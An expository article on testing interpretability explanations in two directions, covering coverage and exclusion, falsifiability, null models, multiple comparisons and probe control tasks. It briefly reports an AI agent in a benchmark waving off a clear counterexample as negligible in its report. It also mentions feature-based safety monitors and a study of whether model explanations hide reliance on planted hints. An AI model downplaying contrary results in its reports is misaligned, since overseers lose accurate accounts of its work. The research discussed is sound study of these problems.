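# Testing what an interpretability explanation rules out, as well as what it covers

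## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and the two directions of testing it

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights learned in training, and nobody can tell by reading them why a language model finished a sentence one way and not another. Researchers therefore build explanations, which describe in words, diagrams or small programs what one part of a network does or how the whole behaves. An explanation can be wrong by leaving out things the network does or by allowing things it never does. An explanation vague enough to allow everything leaves nothing out, so a test that checks only for omissions will always pass it.

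Most explanations start from activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a task. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a dictionary feature, and researchers label it in words after looking at the texts on which it is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries with up to about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Extracted rules replace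 the network with something simpler that should give the same answers, such as a list of if-then statements or a machine with a few states. To find out whether a component matters, researchers overwrite its activations with zeros or averages (ablation) or with activations from another input (patching), then check how the output changes.

### Coverage and exclusion

Each of these explanations divides cases into those it permits and those it does not. Within a given pool of cases, let B be the set where the behaviour actually occurs, and let P be the set where the explanation permits or predicts it. For the label of a dictionary feature, a case is a text, B is the set of texts on which the feature fires, and P is the set of texts that fit the label. For extracted rules, a case might be a whole sequence of steps. B is then the set of sequences the network produces, and P is the set the rules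 allow, which in the extreme is every sequence. For a circuit, a case might pair an intervention with an outcome.

Two ratios then measure the match:

coverage = |P ∩ B| / |B|

exclusion = |P ∩ B| / |P|

P ∩ B is the set of cases in both P and B, and bars around a set mean the number of cases in it. Coverage is the share of real cases that the explanation permits, and exclusion is the share of permitted cases that are real. These ratios are the same as recall and precision in machine learning. If P contains all of B, coverage is 100% and the explanation is an over-approximation, which means it permits everything the network does and perhaps more. If B contains all of P, exclusion is 100% and the explanation is an under-approximation, which means it permits only things the network does and perhaps not all of them.

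Suppose a feature fires on 40 of 1,000 texts, and someone proposes the label "contains a date". The label fits 38 of the 40, so coverage is 95%, and the label looks accurate to anyone who reads only the firing texts. But it also fits 362 texts on which the feature is silent. The feature therefore fires on only 38 of the 400 texts in P, so exclusion is 9.5%. The table compares this label with three other possible labels for the same feature.

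| Label | Texts that fit it | Firing texts among them | Coverage | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any text | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 4% |
| contains a date | 400 | 38 | 95% | 9.5% |
| contains the date of a court ruling | 40 | 36 | 90% | 90% |
| contains the date of a supreme court ruling | 10 | 10 | 25% | 100% |

On coverage alone, the empty label scores highest and the useful one comes third. Coverage can never fall when P is widened, because every case in P ∩ B remains and |B| doesn't change. Testing only coverage is one-sided validation, and it never penalizes an explanation for being made vaguer. Testing only exclusion has the opposite flaw, because a label that picks out a single firing text scores 100%. Two-sided validation tests both, so an explanation can fail by missing real behaviour or by permitting behaviour that never occurs.

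The 4% in the top row is the feature's base rate, the share of all texts on which it fires. A label that carries no information about the feature will score close to 4%, and 9.5% is a little more than double that. Base rates in real dictionaries are much lower. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues built, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), so the average feature in their million-feature dictionary fired on less than 0.03% of tokens. At rates this low, a test set with equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't makes exclusion look far better than it is.

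Both ratios also depend on the pool. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to pick a gender. They imagine toy training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and a single neuron that switches on the masculine article. The labels "doctor" and "male" fit the same sentences in that data, and both get 100% on coverage and exclusion, but only "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession. The pool would need a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse to distinguish the two labels.

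### Specificity and sensitivity

The standard terms in the literature on dictionary features are the reverse of what the words "coverage" and "exclusion" would suggest, which causes confusion. Templeton and colleagues call a feature specific if the relevant concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active, which is the label's coverage. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those known to activate it, which is the label's exclusion. The feature in the example above has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 9.5%.

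The reversal comes from a difference in what predicts what. Those papers treat the feature as a detector for a concept and ask how good a detector it is. Coverage and exclusion treat the label as a prediction about the feature, and ask how good the prediction is. (Doctors use "specificity" in yet another sense, for the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

Poor coverage and poor exclusion cause different problems in practice. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers a monitor that would shut an AI system down if a "code error" feature fired too often, and objects that the feature also fires on many things that are not code errors. In the terms used here, the label has poor coverage, so the monitor would raise many false alarms. If the label had good coverage but poor exclusion, the monitor would raise few false alarms but miss most of the errors.

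### What a good fit leaves out

The case against one-sided tests is older than interpretability. By 2000, experimental psychologists had for more than fifty years supported mathematical theories by showing that the equations fitted their data. The equations had free parameters, which are numbers the researcher adjusts to improve the fit. Roberts and Pashler called this practice a mistake in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), because a good fit doesn't reveal three things that readers need to know to judge how much it should count.

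One is the flexibility of the theory, meaning how much it cannot fit. The label "any text" fits every feature in every network, so its fit to this feature is no evidence for it. Another is the variability of the data, meaning how firmly the observations rule out what the theory cannot fit. If a researcher had looked at four firing texts and found a date in each, the label would have perfect coverage, but a label that held for only half of the feature's firing texts would still produce four out of four about one time in sixteen. The last is the likelihood of other outcomes. A theory can rule out many outcomes and still run no risk of failing if all of those outcomes were implausible anyway. "Written in English" rules out most of the world's text, but on a corpus that is 99% English it will have high coverage for almost any feature, and a reader who does not know the corpus cannot tell that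 this is the reason.

Roberts and Pashler proposed instead that researchers first determine what a theory rules out, then measure how firmly the actual results agree with those constraints, and then check whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted the theory. They also wrote that there seemed to be no theory in psychology that was supported mainly by good fits and had gone on to produce demonstrable progress. Roberts later remarked in *thorstein veblen and experimental psychology* that the point might sound obvious to outsiders, but that the practice continued anyway.

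The idea that an explanation should rule something out is Karl Popper's. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) traced it to Vienna in 1919, when he was working with the psychologist Alfred Adler. He told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. It bothered him that the theory could explain any case. In Adler's terms, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who risks his life to save the child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory could account for both men just as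 easily.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, which hardly anyone would otherwise have expected. If Eddington's expedition of 1919 had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. From this contrast Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for almost any theory if one looks for them, and that they should count only when they result from a prediction that could have failed. "Every 'good' scientific theory is a prohibition", he wrote, and the more it forbids, the better it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* notes a consequence that many people find odd: the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. The explanation "contains the date of a court ruling" was much more likely to fail than "any text", which is certain to fit, and it is far more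 informative.

Popper's criterion shows why a label needs testing in both directions. "Contains a date" can mean that every text on which the feature fires contains a date, which would be contradicted by a single text without a date on which it fires. It can also mean that the feature fires on every text that contains a date, which would be contradicted by a single text with a date on which it doesn't fire. Coverage measures how well the first claim survives, and exclusion measures how well the second does. The label "any text" has no possible counterexample under the first reading. Under the second, it has 960 in the pool of 1,000, because the feature doesn't fire on those texts.

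In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) granted that no one can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always call the experiment unreliable or the discrepancy only apparent. He therefore proposed that scientists should not adopt procedures that protect any statement against falsification. In interpretability, the most tempting such procedure is to broaden the label. A researcher who finds two firing texts without dates can change "contains a date" to "contains a date or some other reference to time", which raises coverage to 100%. This is what Popper called an ad hoc rescue, and only a test of exclusion will show how much less the new label rules out.

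### Falsifiability in interpretability research

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) opens with a line from Popper and argues that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and seldom stated a hypothesis with a clear null outcome and a clear alternative. Its main example was saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark which parts of an input mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after all the network's weights were reset. A plain edge detector, which uses no information about the network, often produced similar pictures, and the saliency maps looked right because edges look important to people.

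The other example was a neuron in a text model that an earlier study had found to track sentiment, that is, whether a passage was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. The label may have described the neuron's firing well enough, but a claim about what the network depends on needs its own test. Leavitt and Morcos also warned that ablation shows only what happens when a unit is removed from a network that learned with it, not whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place. In earlier work, they had tested that directly by training networks with a penalty against neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. Those networks largely did without selective neurons, and some performed better.

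The most useful part of their paper gives four versions of one hypothesis, from very weak to strong. The first, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN is short for deep neural network), is very weak because nobody can say what would count against it. The second predicts that researchers should find selective neurons if selectivity matters. This could fail in principle, but it sets no baseline for how many would turn up by chance. The third predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy on test data. The strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for a feature such as curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing those patterns should do more damage than removing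 single neurons. Even the strong version does not rule out a drop in accuracy on images without curves, so a set of neurons that mattered for everything could still pass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) later made the demand more formal in *Evaluating Explanations*. They count an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for causal mechanisms inside networks, as valid only if it is falsifiable. It must also concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it and trace a causal chain. One reason they give for these criteria is that two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations that each looked valid.

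Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank valid explanations by several virtues, including "Precision", the expected log-likelihood of the data if the explanation is true. An explanation that assigns equal probability to 1,000 outcomes scores log(1/1,000), while one that assigns equal probability to ten scores log(1/10), which is higher. Precision in this sense is close to Popper's idea of content. They distinguish it from precision in machine learning, and it also differs from exclusion. A label that fits only ten texts, none of which makes the feature fire, is very precise in their sense but has an exclusion of zero.

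Some of the best-known work in interpretability includes no test that could refute its explanations. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, audited ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler algorithm) and probing, and found no falsifiability test in any of them. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis and seven had none. Eight relied, wholly or partly, on a validation score such as faithfulness (how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output) instead of stating the assumptions under which the score would support a causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common these omissions are. Lee and colleagues reach a similar verdict by judgement rather than by counting. They rate sparse autoencoders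 and probes as "maybe" falsifiable, and attention maps, which display what parts of the input a model weights most, as not falsifiable.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turned the demand into an experiment. Three language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, always a wrong one. The sentence raised the rate at which the models gave that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers, and Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation made use of the expert's hint. Three kinds of evidence would normally support a yes:

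- A few components carry most of the effect. They may simply matter for producing fluent text.
- Activations patched in from the answering stage shift the explanation. Any foreign activations might shift it.
- A direction in the activations predicts which option the hint named. The information may sit there unused.

Each result could also occur if the identity of the hint played no part, so each needs a control that removes that identity and keeps everything else as similar as possible. In the strongest case, a direction recovered the hint almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and intervening on it had a large effect, clearly larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. Many papers would have included no further control, but a direction that the same procedure fitted to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. According to Eftekharizadeh,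 a failed control means only that the causal claim is "not established" for the pathway under test, since the hint might still reach the explanation by a route that the experiment did not touch.

Popper insisted that researchers agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies this to statements such as "this head is an induction head" (a component that continues patterns it has seen earlier in the text). A sceptic cannot tell from such a statement whether the researcher has found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. If the researcher set a numerical pass mark before the analysis, a claim that misses it has failed, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

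### Why coverage is the easier test

To label a feature, a researcher runs the network over a corpus and collects texts on which the feature fires. A coverage test can check the label against more texts from the same collection, so it needs no separate data. Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 activations of each feature they examined closely and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the proposed description. This kind of score leaves out texts on which the feature did not fire.

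Testing exclusion requires texts that fit the label, whether or not the feature fires on them, and no corpus comes sorted that way. A pattern search can find dates, but for a label like "harmful requests" somebody has to read and judge the texts. Those that would count against the label, because they fit it but don't activate the feature, are scattered among a vast number of unrelated ones. Tian and colleagues, who point out that activating examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do, generated test texts instead. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, had it write ten new texts of the same sort, and counted how many activated the feature.

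A feature may fail to activate on a generated text simply because the text is a poor imitation of the feature's real examples, so the generated texts also had to be tested. Human annotators who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Tian and colleagues also kept written labels out of the procedure. In early trials, automatic descriptions had made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many of the descriptions were too general. Their score therefore measures the exclusion that an ideally worded label would achieve, and a real label that is too broad will do worse.

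Running a text through the network shows whether a dictionary feature fires on it, which settles any doubtful case. Other explanations are harder to check. If extracted rules allow a sequence that never appeared in 10,000 runs of the network, the sequence may be impossible for the network or only rare, and more runs will reduce the doubt without removing it. Counting every unseen sequence as one that never occurs underestimates exclusion, but leaving those sequences out means measuring only coverage.

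## Choosing negative cases and null models before the test

The negative cases a researcher chooses can determine whether an explanation passes a test. Suppose someone tests the label "contains the date of a court ruling" on 40 texts where the feature fires and 40 recipes where it doesn't. No recipe mentions a court, so the label correctly excludes all 40. The label "is about the law" would exclude them too, so the recipes give no reason to prefer either label. Choosing cases after seeing the results is worse, because the researcher can then drop those where the explanation fails.

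The remedy is to prepare in a fixed order. For the court-ruling label, the steps could look like this:

1. Write down the claim and its domain: "On English news and legal texts of up to 200 words, the feature fires if and only if the text contains the date of a court ruling." Without a domain, anyone can later dismiss a failure as out of scope.
2. List what the claim forbids. The feature may not fire on a text without such a date, and may not stay silent on a text with one.
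3. Name the rival explanations. The feature might respond to any date in a legal text, or to the word "ruled".
4. Choose negative cases and null models that separate the claim from its rivals. A text that gives the date of a new law would expose the first rival, and a football report in which the referee "ruled out a goal" would expose the second. A null model is a system or explanation known to lack the claimed structure, which goes through the same test.
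5. Fix the pass mark, for example 85% on both coverage and exclusion.
6. Test once, on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

A pass mark is informative only if the explanation could miss it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four numerical marks for its explanation of a small network that checks brackets, and its own analysis shows that three of them tested nothing. One compared the explanation's weights with the network's, but the explanation was a tidied copy of those weights, so it could not fail. Two others compared the predicted and measured effects of changing components, but the prediction method was mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurement. Only the mark for behaviour was a real test, and the explanation missed it by a factor of 1.74. When the same explanation was used to predict effects in networks trained from other random starting points, the correlation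 was between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the required 0.99.

Eftekharizadeh divided the questions in the expert-hint experiment into three groups: one for building each method, one for settling remaining choices such as where in the network to intervene, and one for a single final analysis. A method that failed during development could be revised, but one that failed the final test could not be replaced, because success reached by trying methods until one works is not evidence.

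### Where negative cases come from

There are four main sources of negative cases, and each catches different errors.

| Source | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Errors that are common in ordinary use | Rare near misses |
| Hard negatives, which resemble the positive cases but lack the behaviour | Reliance on spelling, format or topic | Confusions nobody thought of |
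| Inputs generated to fit the explanation | Explanations that are too broad | Behaviour outside the explanation |
| Active search for counterexamples | Rare failures of any kind | How common the failures are |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why near misses matter with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. The labels "pet" and "animal" both have 100% coverage, but exclusion is 100% for "pet" and only 50% for "animal", because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are animals that don't activate the neuron. If those three pictures had shown cars, both labels would have scored 100% on both measures.

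When a behaviour is rare, random inputs seldom include cases that fit the explanation but lack the behaviour. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000, and a label fits that text and nine others, so its exclusion is 10%. If a test used 50 firing texts and 50 random ones, only about one test in 20 would include a text that fits the label without activating the feature, so the label would nearly always look perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 evaluation metrics by deleting half of the correct concept labels or adding wrong ones, and seeing whether the score fell. Only five metrics passed, and the common shortcut of mixing the most strongly activating inputs with random ones failed.

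Hard negatives are designed to deal with this. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents a given concept. For cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which produced an activation of 44, and "Catalytic converter", which produced 25. The agent rejected the feature because it was responding to the letters "cat".

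The right negative cases help only if someone acts on the results. Another agent, GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed this in its report as negligible. A pass mark set beforehand would have made this result harder to dismiss. Results on the agents' own texts were also a poor guide to results on new texts. Three agents picked features for Portuguese that did not activate on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain but did activate on an English warranty statement. Tan and colleagues conclude that well-designed counterexamples matter more than the amount of searching. The agent with the best overall score, Kimi K3, wrote about 39 texts per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 and came seventh, although the two models differ in many other ways.

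Negative cases can be generated from the explanation itself. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) keeps several competing labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then checks where the label did worst, proposes revisions and tests again, so the loop also searches for counterexamples. One feature was first labeled as expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels all added that the text is in informal French.

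### The dead salmon

Negative cases test an explanation on inputs where it might fail. A null model tests whether the method would have produced an equally good explanation of a system with nothing to explain. The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found small regions of the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. It tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

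Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They cite earlier studies in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They also randomized the weights of BERT, an older language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted this better than chance.

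The correlations are false positives like those in the dead salmon study, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy is real. Even an untrained network passes on information about which words are in its input, and words like "awful" predict a bad review. The only mistake is treating the probe's accuracy as evidence that the network has learned about sentiment.

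Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a test against randomized networks. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and records the score, then runs it on B versions of the network with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random versions and 0.0099 with 100. When trained BERT was compared with 100 random versions, the sentiment probe did far better than random guessing at every layer. The test still could not distinguish it from probes on random networks at any layer, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the test found a difference only in the middle layers.

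The other layers may still carry the information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the input, and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added to that. A third experiment did find a gain from training. Probes read the latitude and longitude of place names from Pythia-160m, a small language model, and by the final layers they did clearly better on the trained network than on versions with random layers and the same embeddings.

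Passing such a test is, in the words of the paper, "a low bar", because several explanations may pass it and still contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output when B is set to zero, and a circuit containing only B does so when A is set to zero. More data will not help researchers choose between them, and neither will preferring the smallest circuit, since the two are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. This intervention rules out that circuit, and setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both.

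Their larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation e is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if A were 1. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers should state which questions they care about, which explanations they considered and how they measure D. They should then report the remaining error, how much the result varies with the data and random seed, which null models they tried, and whether other explanations fit equally well. If some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that do, just as adding the bear to the dogs and the cat eliminates "animal".

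Méloux and colleagues answer the objection that better methods will fix these failures without a new statistical framework. They argue that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are already statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. They exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. One weakness is that their broad claim about standard methods rests mostly on other people's studies, since their own experiments cover only simple correlations and probes on two small models. Another, which they acknowledge, is that a researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, although readers would be able to see the choice.

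### Choosing a null that is hard to beat

A null model represents the possibility that the score came from something other than the claimed structure. It should therefore keep everything else that might produce a high score. A null that removes too much is weak, because almost any explanation would beat it.

In a shuffled-label test, for example, the researcher keeps the network and its activations but assigns the labels to inputs at random, then fits the probe again. This shows how much the fitting procedure can extract from noise. But the sentiment probe on untrained BERT would beat this shuffled baseline, because the words in a review are related to the correct labels. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes the null a method targets from the null its statistic identifies. Shuffling only lets a researcher reject "the activations have nothing to do with the labels", even if they want to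 reject "the network has not learned sentiment".

Randomly initialised networks are harder to beat because they keep the architecture and the input. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, uses them to test whether training adds predictive power beyond the architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the fitted readout. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method for finding concepts in single dimensions of three language models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, where chance is 0.50, but it also scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on untrained versions of the same models. Between a third and a half of the apparent gain over chance was therefore present before training. Sparse autoencoders also need to be tested against untrained models.

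Comparing an explanation with random ones of equal size keeps the trained network fixed and changes only which parts are picked out. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposed a circuit of six attention heads, out of 16, in a network that classifies particle jets. The circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of the 200 sets scored at least as high as the circuit. By the formula above, p is 9/201, or about 0.045, so the circuit passes only narrowly, even though its score looks excellent on its own.

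*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls random sets of equal size a "recommended and common practice" and averages over ten of them. Ten sets are enough for a rough comparison, but they cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. A claim about one particular variable needs an even closer match, such as the direction fitted to scrambled hint labels in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. Even simple comparisons are often absent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still lists missing baselines among the field's problems.

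### What zero failures can show

A clean result also needs a number attached to it. If an explanation fails at a true rate r, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − r)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and with none in 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system writes twelve negative texts for each label, and twelve trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 22% (the approximation is slightly too high for small n). A sequence that extracted rules allow but that never appeared in 10,000 runs of the network could still occur in 0.03% of runs, or 300 times in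 a million.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred prompts made from ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten trials if prompts from the same template succeed or fail together. The bound also applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled from. Finding no failures in 3,000 everyday questions does not bound the failure rate when someone is deliberately trying to cause a failure. The bound also does not apply to an active search that finds no failures, because the searcher did not draw cases at random from a population of interest.

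### Testing many explanations at once

If the researchers had tested only one region of the dead salmon's brain, they probably would have found no activity. At a threshold of 0.05, one test of an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive 5% of the time, but 20 independent tests give at least one 64% of the time. Testing all 131,072 features in the dictionary that Tan and colleagues used would give about 6,500 false positives if none of the features were related to the concept.

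The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for that dictionary becomes 0.0000004, and the test against random networks would need about 2.6 million random versions to reach it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the accepted results will be false on average. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use this procedure to screen features, and also require a minimum effect size because a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The methods are less settled for circuits, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists corrections for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could still develop.

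Picking the best of several explanations creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested whether revision improves labels by counting how often at least one revised label ranked above the original after up to four rounds. This happened for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if one original and four revised labels were ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The individual examples are convincing, but these percentages are weak evidence that revision helps in general.

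Results with no failures also need to be corrected for the number of explanations tested. An explanation that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. If a researcher tests 100 such explanations and publishes only those that pass every trial, about five will be published. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many explanations the researcher tried, including the abandoned ones.

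### Auditing the preparation

Someone other than the researcher can check whether these steps took place. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines for auditors. The draft guidelines include running each method on null baselines, building in negative controls and counterexamples, and reporting cases where the explanation fails. An explanation of a circuit "fails a minimum bar" if it survives randomizing the labels or weights.

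In an imagined audit of a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks, the auditors reproduce the main results and find the data and baselines sound. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they measure the model's preference for "urgent" over "non urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, and the central claim fails. Reproducing the results had not revealed this because it repeated the same measurement.

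Lan and colleagues also built a small tool in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on ten points. Their example was an explanation of a well-known type of circuit, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. It passed eight checks, including those for causal interventions, held-out data and null baselines. It failed on two:

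- **Several random seeds.** The explanation gave no evidence that the same circuit would emerge from other random starting points.
- **Ties in pruning.** The researcher finds the circuit by removing components one at a time, always the least important. When two are equally unimportant, an arbitrary choice between them can lead to a different final circuit. In the tiny network with components A and B, it would decide which of the two the researcher reports.

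Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. Their tool also doesn't check whether the experiments support the evidence it finds in the text. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an AI agent run the code as well. The agent audited 30 interpretability projects, 20 done by AI agents and ten by people. It found at least one inconsistency, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support, in 80% of them, and at least one problem with reproducing the work in over 90%. These rates are on the high side because a project counted as failing if any of three audit runs failed it.

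The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. When Bai and colleagues took away its access to the code or its ability to run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit and the full model, but the agent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. The original experiment had used only some of the examples.

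## Probes: showing that a classifier reads the claimed property and no other

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs a network on labeled inputs, such as sentences marked as past tense or not, and records the activations at one layer and one position for each sentence. These form a vector h, often of several thousand numbers. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for past-tense sentences and low for the others, while the network itself stays the same. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out sentences, which played no part in training.

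High accuracy on held-out sentences means that the probe did more than memorize its training examples. But the held-out sentences usually come from the same collection, so a shortcut that worked in training will still work. If most of the past-tense sentences contain a word like "yesterday", a probe that detects those words will do well. Three claims are easily confused here, and each needs different evidence:

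- The property is decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations predicts it on data of this kind. Held-out accuracy supports this claim and no more.
- The probe tracks the property and not a correlate. This needs cases where the property and the correlate come apart.
- The network uses the property. This needs an intervention, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can read.

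For a probe used as a detector, coverage is the share of real cases it flags, and exclusion is the share of flagged cases that are real. A past-tense probe that had learned to detect the word "yesterday" would fail on both. It would miss "She sold the house" and flag "Yesterday's bread is stale", which is in the present tense.

### Control tasks

In the late 2010s, probes predicted parts of speech and sentence structure from language models' activations with high accuracy, and many researchers took this as evidence that the models represented grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the probes themselves might have learned the grammar. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

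Their control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows their part-of-speech results, in percent, using the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
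|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can memorize random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

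Later work questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb, and makes the task fairly trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. That accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes were used on a model with random weights, so it also depends on the activations. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the network makes words easy to identify, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

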